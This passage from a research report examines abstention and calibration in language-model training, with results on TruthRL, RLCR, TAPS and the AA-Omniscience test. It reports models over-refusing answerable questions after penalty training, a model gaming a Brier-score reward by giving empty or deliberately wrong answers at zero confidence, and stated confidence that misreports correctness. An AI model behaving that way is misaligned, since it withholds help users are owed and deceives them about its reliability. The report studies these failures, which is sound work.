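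A single run with the larger Qwen2.5-7B went differently. Even before training, when given the option to refuse, this model answered only 51% of the questions it could answer. Its median probability of answering easy questions still collapsed by step 10 and stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. The median recovered at some point between steps 6,310 and 7,943 and ended at 1.0. The mean was only 0.65, so the model was still refusing many questions it could answer. In the control run, the median rose to 0.93 within ten steps and then to 1.0.

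These experiments show that the collapse can happen in a real network, although the researchers chose the training questions to make it likely. Grading errors don't explain the result. In a manual check of 3,600 graded answers, most of the automatic grader's errors were right answers marked as wrong. Correcting for this still left average accuracy on the training mixture at about 46%, far below the threshold.

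### Why other models kept answering

TruthRL reduced hallucination without a collapse. Che and colleagues point out that it used a penalty of 1, as did Pan and colleagues, so GRPO's substitution changed nothing. They also suggest that answering every training question may not have lowered the score, especially with the help of retrieved documents. They warn that average reward also rises during a collapse, so a rising average is not evidence of healthy training.

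The point about documents doesn't explain TruthRL's closed-book results. With the two-valued reward, both models got well under half of the test questions right, so answering everything would have produced a net loss at a penalty of 1. The models trained with that penalty still answered many questions. If the training questions were similarly hard, the theory's other conditions probably did not fully hold. For example, a large network may separate easy questions from hard ones better than the theory's limited confidence signal can.

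A penalty of 1 can still make a model refuse too often. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied TruthRL's rewards to Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine queries. It describes an "abstention trap" early in training, when most of the groups that affect abstention contain only wrong answers and refusals. After training, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 83% of the questions and answered 12% correctly. It had answered 23% correctly before training, and it answered 37% correctly when trained with a two-valued reward instead. Llama-3.1-8B abstained on 54%. These models could refuse in their own words, which Che and colleagues had not tested, but they stopped well short of refusing everything.

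Gao and colleagues reduced the problem by rewarding abstention only when no response in the group was correct, and by initially using the two-valued reward for part of the data. This raised Llama's correct answers from 35% to 43%, but wrong answers also rose, from 11.5% to 16.7%.

The theory fits the logic puzzles fairly well. Without a penalty, Mohamadi and colleagues' model got about 84% right and 16% wrong, so answering everything loses score once the penalty exceeds about 5.2. That limit falls between the penalties that left the models selective (up to 5) and those that caused problems (10 and 20). The match is only approximate because accuracy changed during training. On the MATH problems, the same calculation gives a limit of about 7.8, but the model trained with a penalty of 10 still answered 66% of them, so a penalty above the limit can cause a collapse but does not always do so.

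Che and colleagues list other limits. They tested only one family of models, and only on short factual questions. Their proofs don't cover ordinary language models, which use the same weights to decide whether to answer and to produce the answer, though their experiments show a collapse in that kind of model. The analysis also omits common features of real training, such as GRPO's limit on how far one update can move a token's probability.

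### Training confidence instead of refusals

The proposed fix removes "I don't know" from training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence *c* that its answer is right. When people use the model after training, the software shows "I don't know" in place of any answer whose confidence is below a chosen threshold.

To train the confidence, developers need a proper scoring rule, which is a way of scoring stated probabilities that gives the best average score for stating the true one. The Brier score is a common example. It equals (*c* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower scores are better. Suppose that a model's answer to the lighthouse question has a 30% chance of being right. The expected Brier score is then

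- 0.3 × 0.1² + 0.7 × 0.9² = 0.57 if it reports 90%
- 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21 if it reports 30%
- 0.3 × 1² + 0.7 × 0² = 0.30 if it reports 0%.

If *p* is the chance of being right and *c* is the reported confidence, the expected score is (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), which is lowest when *c* = *p*. The push on the reported confidence is 2(*p* − *c*), without the factor *a*(1 − *a*). If the model reports 0% on a question it gets right 95% of the time, the push towards a higher confidence is 1.9, close to its maximum. A factor similar to *a*(1 − *a*) can return if the model writes its confidence as a token, but language models usually start out overconfident, far from the low confidences where this would matter.

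A model trained on the Brier score alone can get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer and reporting 0% confidence. If an answer has probability *p* of being correct and the model reports that probability honestly, its expected score is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0, the best possible score, when the answer is certain to be wrong. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), a model trained this way learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, and its accuracy fell from 63% to zero.

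The remedy is to add a reward of α points for being right. With honest confidence, the expected reward is

α*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = (α − 1)*p* + *p*²,

which rises with *p* throughout if α is at least 1. Che and colleagues recommend a value above 1, because at exactly 1 the incentive to improve vanishes when *p* is 0, and they used 2 in their experiments.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, show that a nearly identical condition applies, namely that the Brier score must count no more than correctness in the reward. If it counts twice as much, a model with less than a 50% chance of being right earns more by answering wrongly on purpose. They found that models sometimes exploit rewards that give the Brier score too much weight on real datasets.

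In Che and colleagues' test, a small added layer estimated the model's confidence from its internal state. On the easy questions, the share of answers that cleared the 0.82 threshold rose from 47% to about 80% in three runs with the 1.5B model, and reached 98% in one run with the 7B model. The repair avoided the collapse, but the 1.5B model's confidence was still a poor guide to whether its answers were correct. Its Brier score improved only from 0.27 to 0.22, and reporting 50% every time would score 0.25.

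### RLCR

The closest method that researchers have tested more widely is RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which Damani and colleagues developed before the collapse theory appeared. The model reasons, answers, discusses what might be wrong with its answer and then states its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of that confidence, so α is exactly 1.

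This reward is closely related to the penalties in earlier sections. The same answer can be graded at every threshold *t* from 0 to 1, with 1 − *t* points if it is right, −*t* if it is wrong and 0 for abstaining. The model counts as abstaining wherever *t* is above its stated confidence. RLCR's reward is exactly twice the average of these scores. Tan and colleagues prove a general version of this result. In principle, a single model trained this way can therefore serve users with any threshold, whereas Mohamadi and colleagues needed a separate model for each penalty.

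Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs from the training questions so that the model would often be unsure. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after grouping answers by confidence.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Six other sets: accuracy | Six other sets: calibration error |
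|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Two-valued reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Two-valued reward, plus a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR made the model's stated confidence far more accurate with almost no loss of correct answers. A separate classifier did nearly as well, but it requires running a second large model. On unfamiliar kinds of questions, the RLCR model's confidence was still off by an average of 21 percentage points, and it sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

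Good calibration also doesn't guarantee good abstention. A model that gets 62% of its answers right and reports 62% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help it choose which answers to withhold. On HotpotQA, RLCR gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Damani and colleagues report that a model trained with RLCR was better calibrated than one trained with a reward for abstaining. But they measured this by preventing the second model from abstaining and asking for its confidence, which it had not been trained to state. Mohamadi and colleagues compared the two approaches on the decision to answer or abstain, using MATH problems. Their penalty-trained models matched an RLCR-style model when errors carried no penalty and scored higher at every other penalty, especially at high ones. The model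 they started from could already solve most of those problems, so the risk that it would learn to refuse everything was low. The case for training a model to state its confidence is stronger on questions it mostly gets wrong, but neither team compared the two approaches on such questions.

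## Reading a model's confidence and withholding weak answers

RLCR trains a model to state its confidence so that software can withhold doubtful answers. But an ordinary model already gives several signs of how sure it is. A developer may therefore be able to skip that training and use a confidence estimator to decide which answers to withhold. A confidence estimator is any method of scoring how likely an answer is to be right.

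### Signals a model already gives

The confidence signal that takes the least computation is the probability the model gave to the tokens of its own answer. This signal is often weak, partly because there are many ways to word a right answer. The model splits probability between "Washington" and "George Washington", so a low figure may reflect a choice of wording rather than doubt about the fact.

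A second option is to have the model check its answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tried this with Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters. They showed a model a question with one of its own answers and asked whether the answer was true. Later studies usually calculate the score as

P(True) = P("True") / (P("True") + P("False")).

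Suppose the proposed answer is that Robert Stevenson designed the lighthouse at Harrow Point. If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.3 and "False" a probability of 0.5, P(True) is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.5), or 0.375.

Larger models were better at this than smaller ones. Models tended to overestimate how plausible their own answers were, but they judged an answer more accurately after seeing several others they had sampled for the same question. For example, "Robert Stevenson" presumably looks less convincing next to "Thomas Stevenson" and "James Douglass".

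Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, the probability that they would answer correctly, which they called P(IK), for "I know". A model that learned this on trivia could partly predict which math and coding questions it could answer, but its probabilities for those were badly calibrated. P(IK) also rose when the prompt included a document about the subject. Because a model could predict its results well just by learning which questions are hard in general, they compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data. Each model was somewhat better at predicting its own results than the other's, which suggests that P(IK) reflects at least some knowledge specific to the model.

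Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers disagree in meaning. The developer samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates

H = −Σ *p* ln *p*,

where *p* is the share of answers in each group. In the lighthouse example, three of five answers named Robert Stevenson and the other two named different engineers. The shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so H is about 0.95. Five identical answers would give 0 and five different ones would give 1.61. "Stevenson, Robert" and "It was Robert Stevenson" count as the same answer, which solves the wording problem. But semantic entropy can't catch a model that makes the same mistake every time, and it costs several extra answers per question.

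A probe uses the model's internal activity instead. Zhang and colleagues, who retrained TruthRL with three different rewards, took the several thousand numbers that represent the model's state at the end of its answer. They fitted a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to predict from those numbers whether the answer was right. A probe adds almost no computation when people use the model, but it needs graded answers for training and access to the model's internals.

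Some of what a probe detects seems to be present before a model becomes a chatbot. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction in the internal activity of Llama and Mistral models that separates true statements from false ones. The direction was very similar before and after the training that turns a base model into an assistant. They used simple statements, such as ones about which country a city is in, and telling true statements from false ones is easier than judging whether one's own answer to an obscure question is right.

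### Claude's default "can't answer" circuit

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes part of the mechanism that decides whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, answers a question. The researchers traced features, which are patterns of internal activity that stand for particular concepts, and found a circuit, on by default, that leads the model to say it lacks the information to answer.

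When a question mentions someone familiar to the model, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for "known entities" switch this circuit off and the model answers. The invented name Michael Batkin does not trigger those features, so the model declines. To test the circuit's effect, the researchers switched on the "known answer" features while asking about Batkin. The model consistently answered that Batkin plays chess.

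The circuit responds to whether a name is familiar, so it can misfire when a model has learned the name but not the fact in question. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the model recognised his name and gave the title of a famous paper he did not write. The same error could occur with the lighthouse question if the name Harrow Point appeared often in the model's training data but the model never learned who designed the lighthouse.

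Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. The result still fits the fine-tuning experiments described earlier, in which models learned to link "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions.

### What stated confidence tracks

The most convenient signal is the model's own statement of confidence, such as "90% sure". People who use a model over the internet often have no other signal, because many companies do not give access to token probabilities or internal activity. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested how informative these statements are. Eight models, including GPT-4o, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3 235B, answered questions and rated their confidence. In a separate step, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or say "I don't know".

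Kumaran found that stated confidence predicted that choice better, on average, than it predicted whether the answer was right. For correctness, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, and a value of 0.5 is no better than guessing at random. Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating scale, AUROC was on average 0.16 higher for the choice than for correctness.

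In the four models that answered without reasoning first, stated confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.68, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for token probabilities. The questions were multiple-choice with single-letter answers, so the wording problem did not arise. One model rated more than 98% of its answers on one test at 100 out of 100, so a filter using those ratings could barely distinguish between answers.

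Part of the gap could arise because a model abstains whenever its confidence falls below some level. Its confidence would then predict whether it abstains very well, even if it were only a rough estimate of whether the answer is correct. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model abstained (median AUROC 0.64), but not whether its answer was correct (0.49).

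This test uses token probabilities as a stand-in for the evidence behind an answer. That is reasonable for the models that did not reason before answering, but less so for the four that did. For those four, stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities in four of the seven cases where Kumaran could compare them.

Probes on Gemma 4 showed a similar gap. One probe used the model's activity just after it answered to predict whether it would later stand by the answer, and reached an AUROC of 0.94. Nobody had mentioned abstaining at that point. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66.

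Stated confidence still has some value. In the main experiments, every model abstained more often on its wrong answers than on its right ones, by 3 to 26 percentage points. But a developer who reads "90% sure" as a 90% chance of being right will often be mistaken. Kumaran suggests that training may reward a cautious or confident style without tying it closely to correctness. RLCR's reward is meant to tie stated confidence to correctness.

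### Answering better and withholding better

A filter and a model trained to abstain can both lower risk, but they are hard to compare fairly because they usually answer different numbers of questions. A model that answers only its easiest 5% of questions will look very accurate. Zhang and colleagues set each filter's threshold so that it answered exactly as many questions as the trained model, then split the difference in risk into two parts.

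Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 wrong. A filter withholds 30 of the answers, and 24 of those are wrong. That leaves 70 answers with 16 errors, so the risk is 16/70, or 23%. Now suppose that training also corrects 6 of those 16 errors but makes 2 of the 54 right answers wrong. The errors fall to 12 and the risk to 17%.

In general, for *N* questions,

risk = *r*₀/*c* − (corrected − spoiled)/(*cN*) − *w*(1 − *c*)/*c*,

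where *r*₀ is the original error rate, *c* is coverage and *w* is the share of withheld answers that were wrong. In the example, *w* is 24/30, or 80%, and the formula gives 0.571 − 0.057 − 0.343 = 0.171. The second term measures better answering and the third measures better withholding. At a fixed coverage nothing else can change the risk.

They applied this to TruthRL with its default reward of 0 for abstaining. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B separately on each of three sets of factual questions, for nine pairs in all. They compared each trained model with a filter on the same model before training. The table gives the average *w*. The first row is calculated from their other figures.

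| What decides which answers to withhold | Withheld answers that were wrong |
|---|---|
| Random choice | about 55% |
| Token probabilities | 59.47% |
| P(True) | 74.84% |
| Semantic entropy | 84.64% |
| TruthRL | 84.29% |

Token probabilities were barely better than chance on these free-form answers, and slightly worse than chance for both Qwen models on PopQA. Semantic entropy did as well as TruthRL without any training, so a developer who compared TruthRL only with token probabilities would overestimate the benefit of training models to abstain.

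TruthRL still had the lower risk, averaging 26.9% against 31.3% for semantic entropy. Its advantage came entirely from correcting more answers than it made wrong, which lowered its risk by about 5 percentage points. It was slightly worse at withholding weak answers, which raised its risk slightly.

This is not very surprising, because TruthRL also rewards right answers. Its models had therefore practised on thousands of questions like those in the test, and the filtered models had not.

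### Training for accuracy and filtering afterwards

The filtered model can be given the same training. In TAPS ("Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select"), Zhang and colleagues first train the model with the two-valued reward and then filter its answers. That reward discourages abstention, but this does no harm here because the filter determines which answers are withheld.

They compared TAPS with TruthRL, R-Tuning and UCPO, a newer reinforcement learning method. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (*UCPO*, 2026) designed it because a fixed reward for abstaining suits some models and questions better than others. A strong model may almost never abstain, while a weak one may abstain far too often. In their tests on math problems, a fixed reward at least halfway between the rewards for a wrong and a right answer pushed Llama-3.1-8B towards always abstaining.

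UCPO compares right and wrong answers only with each other, and sets the advantage of an abstention to γ times that of a right answer, where

γ = [*P*w/(*P*u + *P*w)] × (1 − *P*u) − [*P*r/(*P*r + *P*w)] × *P*u.

*P*r, *P*w and *P*u are the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions in the group. The first part encourages abstention when errors are common, and the second discourages it as right answers increase. In the earlier lighthouse group, with one right answer, one abstention and two wrong answers, γ is 0.42 and the right answer's advantage is 1.41. The abstention's advantage is therefore 0.59, about twice the 0.30 it gets with TruthRL's reward.

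UCPO discards any group that doesn't contain both a right and a wrong answer. The model therefore learns nothing from questions where every attempt fails, which are the ones where it most needs to abstain.

Zeng and colleagues tested UCPO on five sets of math problems. It raised the share of attempted questions answered correctly from 19.1% to 28.5% for Llama and from 75.5% to 79.6% for Qwen3-8B. They did not compare methods when each answered the same share of questions, so some of the gain may come from answering fewer questions.

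The next table shows the average risk in Zhang and colleagues' comparison on factual questions. Within each row, every method answers the same share of the questions. The three TruthRL rows differ in the reward for abstaining during training.

| Method that sets the coverage | Its own risk | Untrained model with semantic entropy | TAPS with semantic entropy | TAPS with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
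| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL (0.5) | 28.1% | 31.4% | 27.5% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL (0) | 26.9% | 31.3% | 27.4% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL (−0.5) | 27.3% | 31.0% | 27.0% | 25.9% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning and UCPO had a higher average risk than a filter on a model with no extra training. Neither test was ideal, because the team used the original form of R-Tuning, which trains on correct answers even to questions the model can't answer, and Zeng's team had tested UCPO on math and multiple-choice questions, not on recalling facts.

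The results against TruthRL were much closer. TAPS with a probe had the lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons, by 1.5 percentage points on average. It won all nine comparisons on Qwen3-8B, the only one of the three models built to reason before answering. On the other two models, it won 8 of 18, and its average risk was 0.3 points higher than TruthRL's. The 27 comparisons overlap heavily because the same nine TAPS models appear three times each. A fair conclusion is that TAPS roughly matched TruthRL on two models and clearly beat it on one.

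TAPS has a firmer advantage in controlling coverage. One TAPS model can serve both a cautious medical service and a casual quiz app, with a different threshold for each. Changing TruthRL's coverage requires retraining, and even then it is hard to control. In a further test, Qwen2.5-7B answered nearly everything when abstentions and errors both received a reward of −1. Raising the reward for abstaining to −0.9 caused a sudden drop in coverage, and raising it further changed little.

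A developer can also filter a TruthRL model's answers, but the filter can only withhold more answers, not supply those the model declined to give. On Qwen3-8B, TruthRL with a filter sometimes had a lower risk than TAPS when both answered few questions, so learning to abstain may still help in such cases.

Accuracy training raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 percentage points in all nine cases, but it often made Llama's own confidence signals, including semantic entropy, less informative for the filter. A likely reason is that the training makes a model repeat one answer more consistently, whether or not it is right. The probe was less affected because the team refitted it after the training. A developer who updates a model should therefore also refit its filter.

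### A learned filter

Terven and colleagues had Qwen3-14B answer 2,000 TriviaQA questions four times each, then trained a small add-on to the same model to predict which answers were right. They compared this learned filter with ordinary P(True) and with reinforcement learning that taught the model to abstain.

They then calibrated both filters' scores on 500 other questions. Calibration changes how many answers pass the threshold but not their ranking.

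The table shows averages for thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85 on new TriviaQA questions and on NQ-Open, a set of real search queries. Points are per 100 questions, with 1 − *t* for each right answer and −*t* for each wrong one.

| Method | TriviaQA: points | Coverage | Risk | NQ-Open: points | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt | −14.12 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −27.86 | 57.1% | 74.1% |
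| P(True), not calibrated | −7.52 | 71.0% | 35.7% | −22.94 | 50.7% | 70.4% |
| P(True), calibrated | 2.42 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −3.08 | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Best reinforcement learning variant | 0.91 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −2.25 | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| Learned filter | 4.25 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −1.20 | 9.5% | 43.0% |
| Always abstaining | 0 | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – |

On TriviaQA, the learned filter let the model answer more questions with fewer errors, though almost all of the gain in coverage came at the higher threshold. At a threshold of 0.65, both filters released about 40% of the answers, of which 23.0% were wrong with calibrated P(True) and 16.2% with the learned filter. At 0.85, calibrated P(True) released 2 of the 2,000 answers, while the learned filter released 20.9%, of which 11.3% were wrong.

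Extra data alone does not explain the improvement. The result hardly changed when the researchers used the same 8,000 graded answers only to readjust the P(True) scores. The learned filter used information about the questions and answers that the original score did not capture, and it ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably (an AUROC of 0.85 instead of 0.78).

The reinforcement learning results are inconclusive. The team tried three training changes: comparing more responses at a time, training on each question at several thresholds, and making the penalty depend on the threshold. Each helped on average, but the direction of the effect varied between training runs, and all three 99% confidence intervals included zero. Raising the threshold in the prompt from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage by only about 2 percentage points in the best variant, compared with about 20 points for the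 learned filter.

These runs used only 504 questions each, so they are weak evidence against reinforcement learning in general. Training a useful filter took about 40 minutes on a single machine, while each reinforcement learning run took about two hours.

On NQ-Open, every method did worse on average than abstaining on every question. The learned filter still ranked answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.79, but its scores no longer corresponded to the same accuracy as on TriviaQA. Only 57% of the answers it scored above the thresholds were right. The team had deliberately kept the TriviaQA calibration to test whether it would transfer. Recalibrating on a few hundred NQ-Open questions might have helped, but a developer often can't know in advance what users will ask.

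### How far to trust the grades

Some of those errors were right answers that the grader had marked wrong. Terven and colleagues graded by exact match, so an answer counted as right only if it matched one of the listed reference answers after minor clean-up. They later checked 150 responses by hand and confirmed all 64 marked right and all 24 marked as abstentions. Of the 62 marked wrong, 40 were actually right, 19 were wrong and 3 were unclear.

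The team chose the sample to cover different kinds of cases, not to represent the whole test, so the share of false alarms among all the marked errors may not be two-thirds. The check was also limited because ChatGPT proposed the labels and one person reviewed them with the reference answers in view.

Correcting the grades barely changed the learned filter's lead over calibrated P(True) on TriviaQA, which went from 1.83 points to 1.80. On NQ-Open, the filter's score rose from −1.20 to −0.40, close enough to zero that the filter may be slightly better than always abstaining. Most responses kept their original strict grades, so the true risks are probably lower than the table shows. The filter's training data was graded the same way, so the filter may have partly learned to predict whether an answer uses the expected wording.

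Using a language model as the grader reduces this problem but does not remove it. Zhang and colleagues compared their grader, gpt-oss-20b, with human labels on 300 responses. It agreed with the labels on 91%, wrongly rejecting 25 correct answers and accepting one response that was not correct. Four newer models, including GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, agreed with the human labels slightly more often, but each accepted 8 to 21 responses that it should have rejected. A strict grader makes every method look riskier than it is, while a lenient one misses false answers that a filter is supposed to catch.

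### Beyond short answers

These two filtering studies tested models with between 7 and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest current models, on short factual questions without documents. Zhang and colleagues suggest next testing larger models, questions answered with retrieved documents, and agents that carry out tasks.

For longer answers, the filter would have to score each claim separately. If a biography contains 30 claims and 3 are false, withholding all of it also withholds 27 true ones. With an agent, withholding one doubtful step may stop the whole task. Neither study measured how often that would happen or what the consequences would be.

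## How often current models admit ignorance without search

Most of the training experiments so far used small models that researchers could retrain. Outsiders can't retrain a commercial chatbot, but they can question it with search switched off and count its right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

### How the main tests treat "I don't know"

AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, is the most useful test for this purpose because it subtracts points for errors. As Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) explain in *AA-Omniscience*, it has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. One asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. An answer of "24.8" is right, "25" is partly right and "28.0" is wrong. A reply that the model isn't certain without checking a source counts as an abstention. The score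 is

100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions,

which sets the penalty for an error at 1 and the answer threshold at 0.5.

The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident and says that abstaining is better than a wrong answer. Even so, all but one of the 36 models in the paper attempted at least 65% of the questions. A model that abstained every time would have scored 0 and ranked fourth. Ordinary users rarely tell a model that it can abstain, so chatbots probably abstain less often in everyday use.

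*SimpleQA Verified* (2025) is Google's cleaned-up version of OpenAI's SimpleQA, which contained some incorrect reference answers. It has 1,000 questions, selected and edited from the original set. Plain accuracy on this test scores an abstention the same as an error, so Anthropic also reports right answers minus wrong ones.

*HalluLens* (2025) includes PreciseWikiQA, a test that generates new short questions from Wikipedia so that models can't have memorised them. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) says the grader first checks whether the model refused, then grades only the answers it gave. Another HalluLens test uses questions about things that don't exist. In the version used in *Lost in Diffusion* (2026), a reply counts as a hallucination if it treats the invented thing as real, so a model can pass by saying that the thing doesn't exist.

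AbstentionBench (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) draws on 20 datasets and covers questions that more knowledge of the world often can't settle. Some have no known answer, leave out necessary information or rest on a false premise. Others are subjective or ask about things that have changed since the model's training.

### The most accurate model and the best score

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a new version of its test without the questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but a score of only 46, because the score subtracts the share of wrong answers, which was 22%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest score, 54.

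Artificial Analysis also gives Gemini 4 Carbon a "hallucination rate" of 11%, which here means wrong answers as a share of the questions that it did not get fully right. Its accuracy follows from two equations:

right − wrong = 54 and wrong = 0.11 × (100 − right).

The solution is about 59% right answers and 5% wrong answers. Claude gave about 9 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones per 100 questions than Gemini. Claude would score higher only if each wrong answer lost less than about 0.54 points.

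The table gives results for these and earlier models, some of them calculated in the same way. The October 2026 rows come from the new version of the test, so they are not directly comparable with the others.

| Model | Date | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Score | Test's "hallucination rate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | Nov 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Nov 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 5 | 49% |
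| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Nov 2025 | 16% | 22% | 62% | −6 | 26% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | Apr 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Aug 2026 | 61% | 24% | 15% | 37 | 62% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Aug 2026 | 65% | 22% | 13% | 43 | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Oct 2026 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Oct 2026 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 11% |

Gemini's lower accuracy doesn't prove that it knows less than Claude, since it might have correctly answered some of the questions it declined. The Claude Fable results may also include a few answers from another Claude model, because Fable's safety filters pass some requests to that model.

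OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also narrowly beat a more accurate model. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis scored it 44 on the old version of the test, against 43 for Claude Fable 5.1. Claude's accuracy was 67%. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy was not among the three highest, which means it was at most 65%, so the model got at most about 21% of the questions wrong, compared with 24% for Claude.

### What the "hallucination rate" leaves out

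Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude Fable 5 both answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, which is their hallucination rate as defined earlier. Artificial Analysis instead counts wrong answers as a share of the questions a model didn't answer correctly, which gives 26% for Haiku and 63% for Fable 5. Fable 5's rate is higher because it got far more questions right, so its wrong answers are divided by a smaller number.

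A model's rate can even get worse when it learns more. Suppose it gets 20 questions right and 40 wrong, and abstains on 40. Its rate is 40/80, or 50%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it abstained on, the rate rises to 40/60, or 67%, even though it still gives only 40 wrong answers.

The measure is still useful for seeing what a model does when it lacks the right answer. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, it ranked first on accuracy and score but 15th on this measure, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI. But the measure doesn't show how often users will see a false answer. It also differs from risk, the share of given answers that are wrong, which can be worked out from PreciseWikiQA's grading of answered questions. Fable 5's risk was about 25%, ignoring partly right answers.

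A very low rate may simply mean that a model abstains often. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a small open-weight model, which must have abstained or been partly right on nearly every question it couldn't fully answer. In October, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%. Its score was at most 46, so it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly and must have abstained or been partly right on at least about half.

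Among larger open-weight models, Jackson and colleagues found in 2025 that general ability was a poor predictor of scores on this test. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored higher than Kimi K2 Thinking, which was newer and stronger at general tasks. MiniMax M2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b also did well on general tests but guessed too often on this one. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis gave MiMo-V2.5-Pro, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, a rate of 25%, the third lowest at the time. Its score was at most 20, so it answered no more than about 36% of the questions correctly.

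### The laboratories' own tests

When the test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to a low hallucination rate, and the positions of OpenAI and xAI mainly to higher accuracy. Anthropic's newer models do well mostly because they answer more questions correctly.

In its June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports four closed-book tests: AA-Omniscience, SimpleQA Verified, a set of its own hard questions, and a set in twelve languages. Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards, had a much better net score (right minus wrong) than the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 on all four. Opus 4.8 had improved on its predecessors mainly by abstaining when uncertain, while Mythos 5 improved by getting more questions right. On three of the four tests, Opus 4.8 still gave the fewest wrong answers of any Claude model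 tested.

Claude Opus 5 followed in July 2026, with a net score of 0.49 on the public AA-Omniscience questions, according to Anthropic's *System Card* from that month. Its accuracy was 11% higher than Opus 4.8's, but its hallucinations were also 6% higher. If these are percentage points, the change was worthwhile unless a wrong answer does nearly twice as much harm as a right one does good. Anthropic also found a "surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

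Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* describes a similar change in Mythos 5.1, which abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score of 0.57 was slightly lower than Mythos 5's, but the difference was within the margin of error.

These scores are well above Artificial Analysis's own. A net score of 0.49 corresponds to 49 points, but Artificial Analysis gave Opus 5 only 37 in August. The prompts, graders or model settings may have differed. Easier public questions probably don't explain the gap, because when Artificial Analysis compared 86 models on the public and private questions in October, the average difference was only 0.2 points. Laboratories' scores shouldn't be ranked alongside Artificial Analysis's.

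OpenAI also tested GPT-5.5 for hallucinations in real conversations that users had flagged, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT 5.5*. This test is closer to everyday use than questions about obscure facts, but it misses false answers that nobody noticed.

### Reasoning training and abstention

In 2025, Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 leading models on AbstentionBench. They found that fine-tuning for reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average. Abstention got worse even on math and science questions, which developers train reasoning models on most directly. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones.

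A likely cause is that nearly all problems in reasoning training have an answer. A model that always tries to reach a solution does well in that training, but it may then invent the information missing from a faulty problem. Liang and colleagues cite earlier work that found this behaviour in models trained with reinforcement learning and called it the "hallucination tax".

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have some internal recognition that a problem can't be solved but answer it anyway instead of abstaining. If so, developers may only need to teach models to act on that recognition.

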